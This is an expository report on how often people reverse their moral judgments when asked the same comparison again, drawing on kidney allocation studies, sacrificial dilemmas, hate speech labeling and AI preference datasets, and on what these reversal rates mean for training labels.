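# Re-asking inconsistent moral comparisons and the stability of moral judgments over time

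## What does it mean to re-ask a moral comparison, and how is stability measured?

Psychologists, survey researchers and developers of AI systems often study moral judgment by showing people two options, called a preference pair, and asking which is better or does less harm. People who see the same pair twice sometimes change their answer, but researchers usually ask only once and treat the answer as a fact about the person. That answer is a weak basis for a hospital policy or a chatbot if the person would have answered differently on another day.

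In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked paid online participants which of two patients should get a single donated kidney, using pairs like this one. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the kidney, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours a week and is obese.

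A harmful-content pair has the same form. In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how to leave a restaurant without paying. One reply recommends a busy evening and a table near the door. The other refuses and calls the person a worthless thief. A rater must judge which reply is more harmful. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) class both small-scale dine-and-dash and verbal attacks as "minor harm" in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a collection of 166,800 comparisons of chatbot replies, so their severity scale would not rank either reply as more harmful.

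Re-asking a moral comparison means giving the same person the same pair of options again. If they pick Patient A one week and Patient B the next, that is a reversal. A pair is a close call if the person values the two options almost equally.

### How an answer becomes a training label

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn first from large amounts of text and later from human comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected these comparisons. Crowdworkers tried to provoke an AI assistant into bad behavior, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and picked the more harmful one. The researchers dropped comparisons in which a worker had expressed only the weakest available preference. They treated the rest as binary and equal in weight,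 so a mild preference counted as much as a strong one.

Developers then usually fit a reward model, a second model that scores each reply, and adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score well. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) contrasts this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the pairs to adjust the chatbot without a separate reward model. Both methods use the person's answer as a fixed label for which reply they chose.

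Cost is one reason developers ask for each comparison only once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI project with about 40 contractors, reports that a single contractor labeled most comparisons "for cost reasons". When developers do pay for extra answers, they tend to ask different people rather than ask the same person again later. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) drew 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labelers. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used one worker per item in its first release and an average of 3.34 different workers per item in the larger one.

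The other reason people are rarely asked to rate the same output twice is habit. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the whole procedure assumes that people have preferences about the replies and that the task captures them. On that assumption, asking again would add nothing. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. A recent exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for which ten people returned after three days and compared the same chatbot replies again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

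### How a pair comes to be flagged

A flagged pair is one whose recorded answer conflicts with something else. The clearest conflict is with the same person's answer on another day, but detecting it requires a dataset in which people answered the same pair more than once.

A cycle can appear even when no comparison is repeated. Suppose someone gives the kidney to Ann over Ben, to Ben over Cal, and to Cal over Ann. No ranking of the three patients fits all three answers, so at least one answer must be dropped, though nothing shows which. Checking for cycles is a rather weak test of consistency. Only two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three pairs are cycles, so a person who tossed a coin for every pair would go undetected three times in four. Some collection methods also rule out cycles. Ouyang's contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, and each ranking supplied 6 to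 36 comparisons. Comparisons from a single ranking are always consistent with each other, however unsure the contractor was.

Developers can also fit a model to all the answers and look for answers that differ from its predictions. In *RLTHF* (2025), the fitted model's predictions differed from 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The researchers reversed those labels, and a chatbot trained on the reversed set improved more than one trained on the original, so many of those labels were probably slips. But the predictions of a model that has learned the majority's preferences will also differ from the answers of a minority who meant what they said. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that, with one annotation per comparison, wrongly recorded answers can be recovered only where the two options'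 scores are far enough apart, so more information about close calls has to come from more answers.

The remaining kind of conflict, with other people's judgments, is very common. Crowdworkers in the larger BeaverTails release agreed on which reply was less harmful 61 percent of the time, and Bai's team found about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. Such a conflict doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of harm ratings, traces judgments of harm to both the content of a prompt and the traits and values of the person judging it.

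### Propensity and the Bradley-Terry model

It helps to think of an answer as reflecting a propensity rather than as simply right or wrong about the person. The propensity is the probability q that the person chooses a given option each time the pair appears. Someone with q = 1 for Patient A always picks Patient A, while someone with q = 0.5 is equally likely to pick either patient.

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects q with how much the person values each option. It gives option A a score s(A) and option B a score s(B), and sets

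q = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

where q is the probability of choosing A. Equal scores give q = 0.5. A gap of 1.8 gives about 0.86, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Boerstler and colleagues built each patient's score by adding up features such as years of life gained and years on the waiting list, with weights fitted separately for each participant. In a reward model, a neural network produces the score from the text of the reply. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is still the most common basis for training reward models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a caution: the model is useful because it makes training simple, not because it captures every source of variation in preferences.

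Under this model, even a person whose scores never change is expected to reverse some judgments, most often on close calls. Occasional cycles arise in the same way. But no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a cycle that comes back every time, because scores are numbers and numbers can always be put in order.

The formula also gives the chance of a reversal if q stays the same and the second answer does not depend on the first. The person can pick A and then B, or B and then A, each with probability q(1−q), so the chance that the two answers differ is 2q(1−q). For q = 0.86 this is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24 percent, so someone who leans strongly to one side will contradict an earlier answer about one time in four.

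Both assumptions can fail. Someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, which hides some of the wavering, and someone who has reconsidered may now have a different q. Boerstler and colleagues tried to limit the influence of memory by swapping the patients' left and right positions and shuffling the order of their features.

### Four measures that do not match

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that get the same answer twice. This is called test-retest agreement, or intra-annotator agreement in annotation studies, when both answers come from one person, and between-person agreement when they come from two people.

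Cohen's kappa corrects percentage agreement for chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The correction depends on how often each label is used. If a worker labels the same replies twice, calls half of them harmful each time, and gives matching labels on 92 percent, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.84. If another worker also matches on 92 percent but calls only 5 percent of replies harmful each time, chance agreement is 90.5 percent and kappa is only 0.16. Converting a kappa back into a percentage therefore requires knowing how common each label is. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between people who judged whether borderline prompts were harmful, which would correspond to about 78 percent agreement if both labels were equally common.

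Psychologists more often use ratings on a scale and report the test-retest correlation, r, between the ratings on two occasions. It reaches 1 when the second ratings rise and fall exactly in line with the first, even if some verdicts change. If everyone moved one point toward "should not do it", r would still be 1, though some people would have crossed the middle of the scale. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, therefore counted any change in a rating as a shift and only a change across the midpoint as a reversal. Their participants rated dilemmas in which one death would save five people. On the Transplant dilemma, r was 0.61 and 8 percent of people reversed. On the Baby dilemma, r was higher, at 0.74, even though 12 percent reversed. This is probably partly because people who reversed on Transplant moved further, by an average of 4.6 points on a seven-point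 scale compared with 3.4 on Baby, and a few large changes lower a correlation a lot.

Response stability, which suits pairs that a person sees many times, is the share of answers that match the person's most frequent answer. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten scores 80 percent, as does someone who picks Patient B eight times. The lowest possible score is 50 percent, but a person with no leaning will usually score higher, because ten tosses of a fair coin seldom split evenly. The average score from coin tosses is 75 percent for two tosses, about 62 percent for ten, and 59 percent for twenty. A score of 70 percent over ten answers is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, since ten coin tosses produce a score at least that high about one time in three.

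The table shows these measures for two imaginary people. The figures assume that each person's answers are independent and, for kappa, that the person leans toward each side in half of the pairs.

| Measure | Coin-tosser (q = 0.5) | Strong leaning (q = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers differ | 50% | 24% |
| Test-retest agreement | 50% | 76% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.52 |
| Response stability, two answers | 75% | 88% |
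| Response stability, ten answers | 62% | 86% |

Boerstler and colleagues report average response stability of about 86 percent on disputed kidney pairs, while Abercrombie and colleagues report that annotators repeated their labels 74 percent of the time across four text-labeling tasks. Most of this difference comes from how the studies measure stability. Someone who favors one answer to a kidney pair 86 percent of the time will have a test-retest agreement of only 76 percent.

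When q is an average across participants, 2q(1−q) gives the most disagreement one should expect between two answers from the same person. For example, if half the participants never change their answers and the other half have q = 0.72, the average is still 0.86, but two answers differ 20 percent of the time instead of the 24 percent the formula gives.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

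AI developers usually publish between-person agreement, which cannot stand in for test-retest agreement. The 61 percent agreement in BeaverTails, for example, could arise in either of two ways. If every worker picks the less harmful reply with probability 0.73, two workers agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61 percent. Agreement is also 61 percent if 73 percent of workers always pick one reply and the remaining 27 percent always pick the other. If asked again, about 39 percent of workers would change their answer in the first case, and none would in the second. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers would give the same score gap in both cases.

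Only asking the same people again can distinguish these cases. For pairs with two options, average test-retest agreement exceeds between-person agreement by twice the variance of q across people. The excess is zero if everyone has the same propensity, and it grows as people settle on opposite sides. The kidney pair described at the start is close to the case where people have settled on opposite sides. Participants chose Patient A 53 percent of the time overall, while the average participant chose the same patient in 86 percent of presentations.

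Abercrombie and colleagues combine the two kinds of agreement in a diagnostic grid. When people disagree with each other but not with themselves, they take this as a sign of real differences of perspective. When people also disagree with themselves, they take it as a sign of an ambiguous or difficult item, or of careless work. The idea is sensible, but their own small test, with 16 annotators and 50 items per task, did not support it. Experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but these categories did not explain the agreement figures, and the experts agreed poorly with each other on how to sort the items. The two kinds of agreement therefore show how much of the variation lies within people and how much between them, but other evidence is needed to explain why it occurs.

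### Stability and correctness

Instability limits how often a person's moral judgments can be correct. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. If a person answers 24 percent of comparisons differently the second time, at least one of the two answers to each of those comparisons is wrong, so at most 88 percent of the person's answers across both rounds can be right. This assumes that each comparison has a correct answer and that the person learned nothing relevant between rounds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong do not object to people changing their minds for a reason.

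High stability, however, does not guarantee that a judgment is sound. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person may answer identically every time and still measure something other than what the developers intended. Nor does a stable choice between two bad replies make the chosen one good. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the replies that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. They judged 43.7 percent of them to be harmful and chosen only because the alternative was worse. The same workers might well have made the same choices if asked again.

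Instability can also be harmless from the chooser's perspective. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who is indifferent between two patients may pick one today and the other tomorrow while following the same rule. They add that the patients themselves will care which one is picked.

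## How often do people reverse their verdicts on moral dilemmas?

People reverse about one verdict in seven when they judge the same life-and-death dilemma twice, a week apart. When they repeatedly choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in cases that divide opinion, about one repeat in five contradicts an earlier answer. Both figures come from very few studies. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong knew of only one earlier study that had directly tested whether verdicts on dilemmas stay the same.

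### Six dilemmas, one week apart

In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's stories, called sacrificial dilemmas, one death would save five people. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) gives the stories in full. In Gas, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can push a switch to send the gas into a smaller room with one worker. In Transplant, a surgeon can cut a healthy patient's artery during a routine operation and use the patient's organs to save five others.

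Participants rated each of six acts from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning "Neither", and rated the same acts again six to eight days later. The researchers renamed the characters for the second round so that fewer participants would realize they had read the stories before. Of 461 people recruited through Prolific, an online panel of paid participants, 288 completed both rounds and passed the attention checks.

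When people rated the six dilemmas a second time, 14 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, reversing the original verdict. The reversal rate ranged from 8 percent on Transplant to 20 percent on Gas. Overall, 49 percent of ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and the test-retest correlation averaged 0.66 across the dilemmas.

Instability looks more common when counted by person, since 54 percent of participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse, that figure would have been about 59 percent. The two figures are close, so the reversals probably came from many participants rather than a small careless group.

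The 14 percent leaves out people who answered "Neither" on one occasion and took a side on the other, who account for about another 11 percent of the ratings. Preference pairs usually have no "Neither" option. If these people had been forced to choose, and had picked each side equally often, about half of them would have reversed, bringing the total to roughly 20 percent. The even split is only a guess, but the 14 percent is probably too low for a task with two options. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a two-option scale for future studies, partly because someone who gives a rating one point from the midpoint may be basically undecided.

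### The same kidney pairs, up to twenty times

Asking someone the same question twice can reveal a change of verdict, but not which verdict the person usually gives. Boerstler and colleagues could measure the usual verdict because they repeated some questions many times. In the larger of their two studies, participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, so someone who attended all ten sessions saw each of those pairs 20 times.

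The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, had an elderly dependent and could work 30 hours a week, while the second would gain 10 years, had no dependents and could not work. Participants chose the first patient 99.7 percent of the time. The researchers designed the other three pairs to divide people, and participants did split over them.

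In the larger study, response stability averaged between 99.0 and 99.6 percent on the easy pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 percent on the six disputed ones. Individual participants ranged from 50 to 100 percent on the disputed pairs, and only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answer every time to all six. In the smaller study, with 19 people and one presentation per session, stability was about 99 percent on easy pairs and 90 to 95 percent on the three pairs meant to be disputed. But two of those three were not very controversial, so the larger study is the better guide to hard cases.

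Misclicks explain few of these reversals. After each choice in the larger study, participants saw a window naming the patient they had chosen and could either confirm or go back. They went back less than 2 percent of the time, even on the disputed pairs. Some may have confirmed out of habit, but people who contradicted an earlier answer and then confirmed the new one usually meant to give it.

Six pairs are weak evidence about a person's kidney judgments in general, so Boerstler and colleagues also looked at the pairs they did not repeat. For each participant, they fitted a separate statistical model to the answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million pairs that the patient features allow. On average, the predictions of two models of the same person matched for 79.6 percent of these pairs.

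Part of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. To estimate how much, the researchers ran the same procedure on answers generated by a fixed rule, which always favored the patient who had waited longer and used the other features only to break ties. Those models agreed on 88.6 percent of pairs, nine percentage points more than models of one person in two sessions. This gap suggests that participants decided somewhat differently from session to session. It may overstate the change, because a perfectly consistent person who weighs five features at once would be harder to model than this simple rule. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4 percent of pairs, only about six points less than models of the same person.

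Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with far more people. They described each patient by eight features and offered up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Six pairs again appeared twice per session, ranging from the two easiest, where seven of the eight features favored the same patient, to the two hardest, where the features split four and four. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 percent and was lowest on the easiest pairs.

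That range needs careful reading because the paper's verbal definition of response stability is garbled. It describes the share of answers that *deviate* from a person's most frequent choice, which would be instability. The formula beside it divides the number of times the person made the most frequent choice by the number of times the pair appeared. This formula fits the paper's stated range of 0.5 to 1 and is the same measure Boerstler and colleagues used. So an instability of 20 percent means that one in five answers departed from the person's usual choice. Two answers from the same person to the same pair differ more often than that.

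### How often two answers differ

Anyone who plans to ask a question twice needs to know how often the two answers will differ. The formula 2q(1 − q) gives the figure for a known propensity, but a study supplies only a limited number of answers, so the figure has to come from counting. Suppose a person sees a pair ten times and picks Patient A eight times. Ten answers form 45 possible pairs of answers. In 16 of them (8 × 2) one answer is A and the other is B, so two answers drawn from this person's record differ 36 percent of the time. In general, for a person with stability m over n presentations, the share is

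2m(1 − m) × n/(n − 1)

As with q, a group average gives too high a figure here, and the fix is to subtract the variance. If M is the group's mean stability and s is the standard deviation across people, then

D = 2(M(1 − M) − s²) × n/(n − 1)

where D is the share of repeated answers that differ. For the kidney pair described at the start of the report, M is 0.864 and s is 0.144. The first part of the formula gives 2 × (0.1175 − 0.0207), or 19 percent. Participants saw each repeated pair about 18 times on average, and multiplying by 18/17 raises the result to about 20 percent. Leaving out the variance would have given 25 percent.

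If only the mean is known, setting s to zero gives the highest possible D. The lowest comes from a group in which some people always give the same answer and the others answer as if tossing a coin, which gives D = (1 − M) × n/(n − 1). Participants in Keswani and colleagues' study saw each repeated pair about eight times on average, so two answers to their hardest pairs would differ between 23 and 37 percent of the time.

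The table applies these conversions. The kidney figures are calculated from the published averages, while the dilemma figure is a direct count.

| Study | People | Period | Items | Two answers on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288 | 6–8 days | Six dilemmas, with a "Neither" option | 14% (8–20% by dilemma) |
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | 52 | Two weeks | Easy kidney pairs | 1–2% |
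| Same study | 52 | Two weeks | Disputed kidney pairs | 18–22% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | About 4–8 days | Easiest kidney pairs | 7–13% |
| Same study | 404 | About 4–8 days | Hardest kidney pairs | 23–37% |

Reversal rates differ more between easy and hard items within a study than between studies. A single reversal rate for moral judgment therefore means little, because researchers largely determine it by choosing which items to repeat. A developer's dataset would have its own mix of easy and hard pairs. If 70 percent were as easy as the easy kidney pairs and 30 percent were as hard as the disputed ones, people would contradict themselves on about 7 percent of pairs overall, nearly all of them hard.

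### Why totals look steadier than single verdicts

Some research suggests that moral judgments are more stable, mostly because it doesn't measure how often people reverse individual verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found one earlier study, by Helzer and colleagues (2017). Participants said yes or no to five actions in sacrificial dilemmas, and some of them did so again at least eight days later. The researchers averaged each person's five answers from each session and found a correlation of 0.66 between the two averages. They called the judgments highly consistent.

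Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found a correlation of 0.66 and describe it as a replication. But their figure is the average of six correlations, each for a single dilemma, whereas the earlier figure is one correlation between averaged scores. Averaged scores should usually be more stable than scores for a single dilemma, so the match may be a coincidence.

The reason is that each verdict reflects a lasting leaning together with whatever swayed the person that day. When researchers add up many verdicts, the leanings accumulate and the day's accidents partly cancel. Suppose that the accidents affecting different verdicts are independent. Let r be the test-retest correlation of a single verdict and c the correlation between two different verdicts. The total of k verdicts then has a test-retest correlation of

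R = (r + (k − 1)c) / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Suppose that answers to the same yes-or-no question on two occasions have a correlation of r = 0.5, and that answers to different questions have a correlation of c = 0.2. If people split evenly on each question, a quarter of the verdicts reverse. Yet the correlation between the two occasions is 0.82 for the total of ten verdicts and 0.91 for the total of 24. A psychologist could rightly call the total stable even though each verdict has a one-in-four chance of reversing.

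The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how stable single verdicts were in the study by Helzer and colleagues, who reported a correlation of 0.66 for an average of five verdicts. If c was 0.2 there too, the correlation for a single verdict would be only about 0.39. Coarse yes-or-no answers would explain some of the difference from the seven-point ratings.

Adding up verdicts helps only if they have something in common. If c is zero, R equals r no matter how many verdicts are added. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) summarizes a month-long study by Luke and Gawronski that includes both strong and weak totals. The study used the CNI model, which estimates three scores from a person's answers to a large set of dilemmas. The standard sets contain 24 or 48.

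Each basic story comes in four versions. In one story, a hospital director is responsible for a foreign student with a rare virus. In two versions, the director can give the student a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but would kill her. In the other two, the director can take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment that would save her, at the risk of spreading the virus. In one version of each pair, the virus is deadly to children and seniors, and in the other it causes only stomach cramps. Someone who attends to consequences will answer differently depending on how dangerous the virus is. Someone who follows moral norms will refuse to kill the student and agree to save her, however dangerous the virus is. A third kind of person prefers to do nothing in all four versions.

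Among American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the scores for consequences and norms had test-retest correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 over one month, while the score for preferring inaction had a correlation of only 0.41. Gawronski and Ng attribute this partly to low internal consistency (a low c in the formula), meaning that the answers behind the inaction score did not correlate well with each other even within one session. The two high correlations are good evidence that people's general moral outlook lasts for at least a month, but they don't measure how many participants would have given the student the drug on one occasion and refused on the other.

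Moral questionnaires show the same difference between total scores and single answers. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight people give to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, partly by asking whether they agree with general statements. The published test-retest results that Rehren collected show that even total scores are not always stable. They ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 for 123 students after about five weeks, and from 0.46 to 0.75 for 137 people after a month.

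Rehren also reanalyzed public data on 127 people who had answered the questionnaire three times, and counted reversals on the individual statements. Between 13 and 20 percent of answers were reversed over the first two and a half years, depending on the topic, and between 10 and 15 percent over the following year. These rates were similar to those for dilemmas, although Rehren had expected dilemmas to be less stable than general statements because they are difficult by design.

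Surprisingly, people reversed about as many dilemma verdicts in one week as they reversed general statements in one or two years. If reversals came mainly from slow changes of opinion, a week should produce far fewer of them. The comparison is inconclusive because the people and the questions were different, but it fits better with people wavering from day to day. A third round of the dilemma study, a week after the second, also supports this explanation.

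How much these reversals matter depends on whether someone collecting moral judgments uses a person's total across many answers or a single answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that researchers sometimes use one dilemma to classify a person as utilitarian (someone who judges acts by their results) or deontological (someone who judges them by moral rules). By their estimate, about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later. A training label for a preference pair is also a single answer. A model fitted to hundreds of one person's answers is closer to a total, so some of the reversals will cancel out, but reversals on close calls will still make it less clear where the model should switch from one verdict to the other.

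### Dropout, online samples and invented patients

All these studies lost many participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong analyzed 62 percent of the people they recruited, and Boerstler and colleagues 63 percent. Keswani and colleagues analyzed 29 percent, and only 9 percent of their participants (132 of 1,410) completed all five sessions. People who return for every session and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who don't, so the published reversal rates are more likely to underestimate than overestimate the rate among paid online participants in general.

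If everyone who dropped out of the dilemma study or failed a check had picked points on the seven-point scale at random both times, they would have reversed 37 percent of their verdicts, and the overall rate would have risen from 14 to about 23 percent. That assumption is rather extreme, so dropout is unlikely to have hidden a reversal rate far above 20 percent. The same reasoning is much less reassuring about Keswani and colleagues' figures, because most of their participants are missing from the analysis.

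Excluding slow answers may also have lowered the kidney figures a little. Both teams removed responses with unusually long reaction times, and on Boerstler and colleagues' disputed pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer on average. Long sessions could have raised the figures, because a person who has already compared several hundred pairs of patients may well be bored and may answer less consistently than someone who faces a single decision.

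The samples are also narrow in other ways. About 95 percent of the participants in the dilemma study were British and 70 percent were women, while most participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues lived in the United States. None of the studies tested transplant doctors, patients or professional ethicists, so a hospital that wanted to base a policy on its doctors' judgments would have to test those doctors. The figures probably apply better to people who label data for AI developers, since many of them are also paid online workers with no personal stake in the answer.

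Finally, the choices in these studies were hypothetical. The researchers told participants in the dilemma study to suspend disbelief because the stories are so outlandish. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that people might be much more consistent when facing such choices in real life, and that some of the reversals could be measurement error from participants who did not take the task seriously. This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about moral character from the 14 percent figure. It is a weaker objection to using the figure to predict reversals in a dataset, because those answers also come from people reading about invented cases on a screen.

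People's views on issues they care about may well last longer. Luttrell and Togans (2021) combined five studies that tracked attitudes toward 19 topics over time, and found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as based in morality, although the size of the effect seemed to vary by topic. A person can therefore hold a moral conviction for years and still change their answer about which of two strangers should get a kidney.

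## How stable are judgments of harmful or offensive content?

Paid annotators who label a post as hateful or offensive, and label it again at least two weeks later, contradict their first answer about a quarter of the time. Trained annotators with detailed guidelines have been much more consistent, though on easier material. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published study in which people judged twice which of two harmful AI replies was worse, so a reversal rate for such pairs has to be estimated from similar tasks.

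Researchers have seldom asked annotators to label the same content twice, even when the labels are simple. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), the researchers wrote that they knew of no earlier hate speech project that had checked whether annotators agreed with themselves.

### Labeling the same post twice

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, recruited 30 native German speakers who spoke English as a second language. Participants read 96 texts, half in each language, on subjects such as Black Lives Matter and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and marked each one as hateful or not hateful. The researchers gave them a short definition and one example of each kind, and otherwise left them to use their own judgment. Two to eight weeks later, participants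 labeled the same texts again, half of them now in the other language. The analysis covers the 22 people who finished both rounds and passed every attention check.

On average, they gave a text the same label 74.5 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.49. Agreement was slightly higher when the language changed (76.9 percent) than when it stayed the same (72.3 percent), though with so few texts, the gap may well be chance. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier experiments found that people judge moral dilemmas differently in a second language. Only the same-language half of the study is an exact repeat, so 72.3 percent is the better estimate of how often people repeat their label when they see an identical item again.

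Individual participants' self-agreement ranged from 20.0 to 91.6 percent. The lowest score is odd because a person who guessed on every text would agree with themselves about half the time. Perhaps this participant called nearly everything hateful in one round and very little in the other. Someone who did that would still have passed the attention checks, which were all clear-cut examples of hateful language. Without this person the average rises to about 77 percent, so they alone don't account for the result.

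The label that most participants chose for a text was more stable than individual participants' labels, because individual changes in opposite directions partly cancel. This majority label stayed the same for 88.4 percent of texts, with a kappa of 0.77. Still, it reversed on about 11 of the 96 texts, and few projects can afford 22 annotators per item. It also matched the dataset's original labels, which came from a different group, on only 71.7 percent of texts.

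In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues found nearly the same rate for offensive language. Their 16 annotators gave a text the same label 74.4 percent of the time when they judged it again after two weeks. The researchers had picked texts on which the original annotators disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on an ordinary mix. The hate speech study did not select for disagreement, so the close match between the two figures is partly a coincidence.

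The same 16 people also did three tasks with little or no moral content. They repeated their answer 72.6 percent of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another, 69.2 percent when judging whether a text was positive or negative, and 80.5 percent when judging how a word referred to something else in the text. The first two tasks had three possible answers, which makes agreement harder. Still, judgments of offensiveness were not clearly less stable than judgments of whether one sentence followed from another, which suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from labeling difficult text in general, not from moral judgment in particular. Every annotator's agreement with themselves across all four tasks fell between 67.5 and 81.5 percent, so a few careless people can't explain the inconsistency either.

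### Trained annotators with guidelines

The hate speech researchers knew of only one earlier figure for a similar task, and it was much higher. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) studied messages that people had sent to three chatbots. Its annotators agreed with themselves on whether a message was abusive with a kappa of 0.89. About 20 percent of its labels were "abusive". If the repeated messages had the same mix, this kappa corresponds to about 96 percent agreement.

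The annotators were eight gender studies students. They first labeled three trial batches of 100 messages and discussed their disagreements, and the researchers revised the labeling scheme after each batch. This preparation probably helped, but the messages were also easier to judge than the posts in the hate speech study. They averaged five to seven words, most were plainly harmless, and only about 16 percent of the abuse was implicit. Cercas Curry and colleagues describe the students' agreement with themselves as only moderate on the harder question of whether abuse was explicit or implicit.

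Guidelines also change what an annotator's consistency measures. The students applied a shared scheme with defined severity levels, while the bilingual participants mostly reported what they personally found hateful. More detailed rules would probably make labels more repeatable, but the labels would reflect the rules more and the annotators' own moral judgment less. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer wants to learn.

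### Wavering compared with real disagreement

Comparing how often people disagree with themselves and with each other gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from wavering and how much from different views. In the hate speech study, two people disagreed about a text 35.8 percent of the time, while one person disagreed with their own earlier label 25.5 percent of the time. Asking the same person twice instead of asking two people would therefore have removed less than a third of the disagreement.

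The table makes the same comparison for offensive language and for the kidney pair from the start of the report. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Task | Two people differ | One person differs on repeat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 35.8% | 25.5% | 71% |
| Offensive or not | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| One disputed kidney pair | about 50% | about 20% | 40% |

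Most of the disagreement over the kidney pair comes from people leaning toward different patients. In the two labeling tasks, most of the disagreement would appear even if everyone had the same leanings. The kidney pair is only one item, so the contrast may be smaller for other kidney pairs. But a developer who sees two annotators disagree about whether a post is offensive can't assume that their values differ.

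### The same request in different words

AI developers also collect ratings of how harmful a request is. *PluriHarms* has 15,000 such ratings, from 100 Americans who each judged 150 prompts in a session that typically lasted about an hour. For each prompt, they imagined an AI assistant giving a helpful and accurate answer, and rated the potential harm from 0 to 100.

No prompt appeared twice, so the dataset cannot show how often people change a rating when they see the same prompt again. Ghafouri and colleagues instead used software that measures similarity of meaning to find prompts that closely resembled each other. This gave them seven pairs of prompts and 673 cases in which one person had rated both prompts in a pair. In 240 of these cases, or 36 percent, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which the researchers counted as inconsistent.

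That figure is far too high as a measure of instability, because four of the seven pairs really do differ in harm. In one of them, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Someone who gives the second prompt a much higher score has noticed that it is more intrusive. The researchers' own appendix classifies such ratings as correct, and by its definitions they make up about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its definitions don't fit the average ratings.)

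The other three pairs are a fairer test because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts in each were the same request in different words. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 percent of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5 percent, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent. The largest gap came from one person who rated the first request for help running a nuclear reactor unsafely 100 and the second 0.

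The three pairs behaved quite differently, as the individual results show:

| Subject of the pair | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Unsafe operation of a reactor | 80 and 65 | 24% |

Neither question about bank executives is harmful, so the 5 percent roughly indicates how often people slip or misuse the scale. The software pair is the most informative because its averages don't show how much individual ratings changed with the wording. The two versions received almost the same average rating, but more than one person in five changed their rating by over 30 points, some up and some down.

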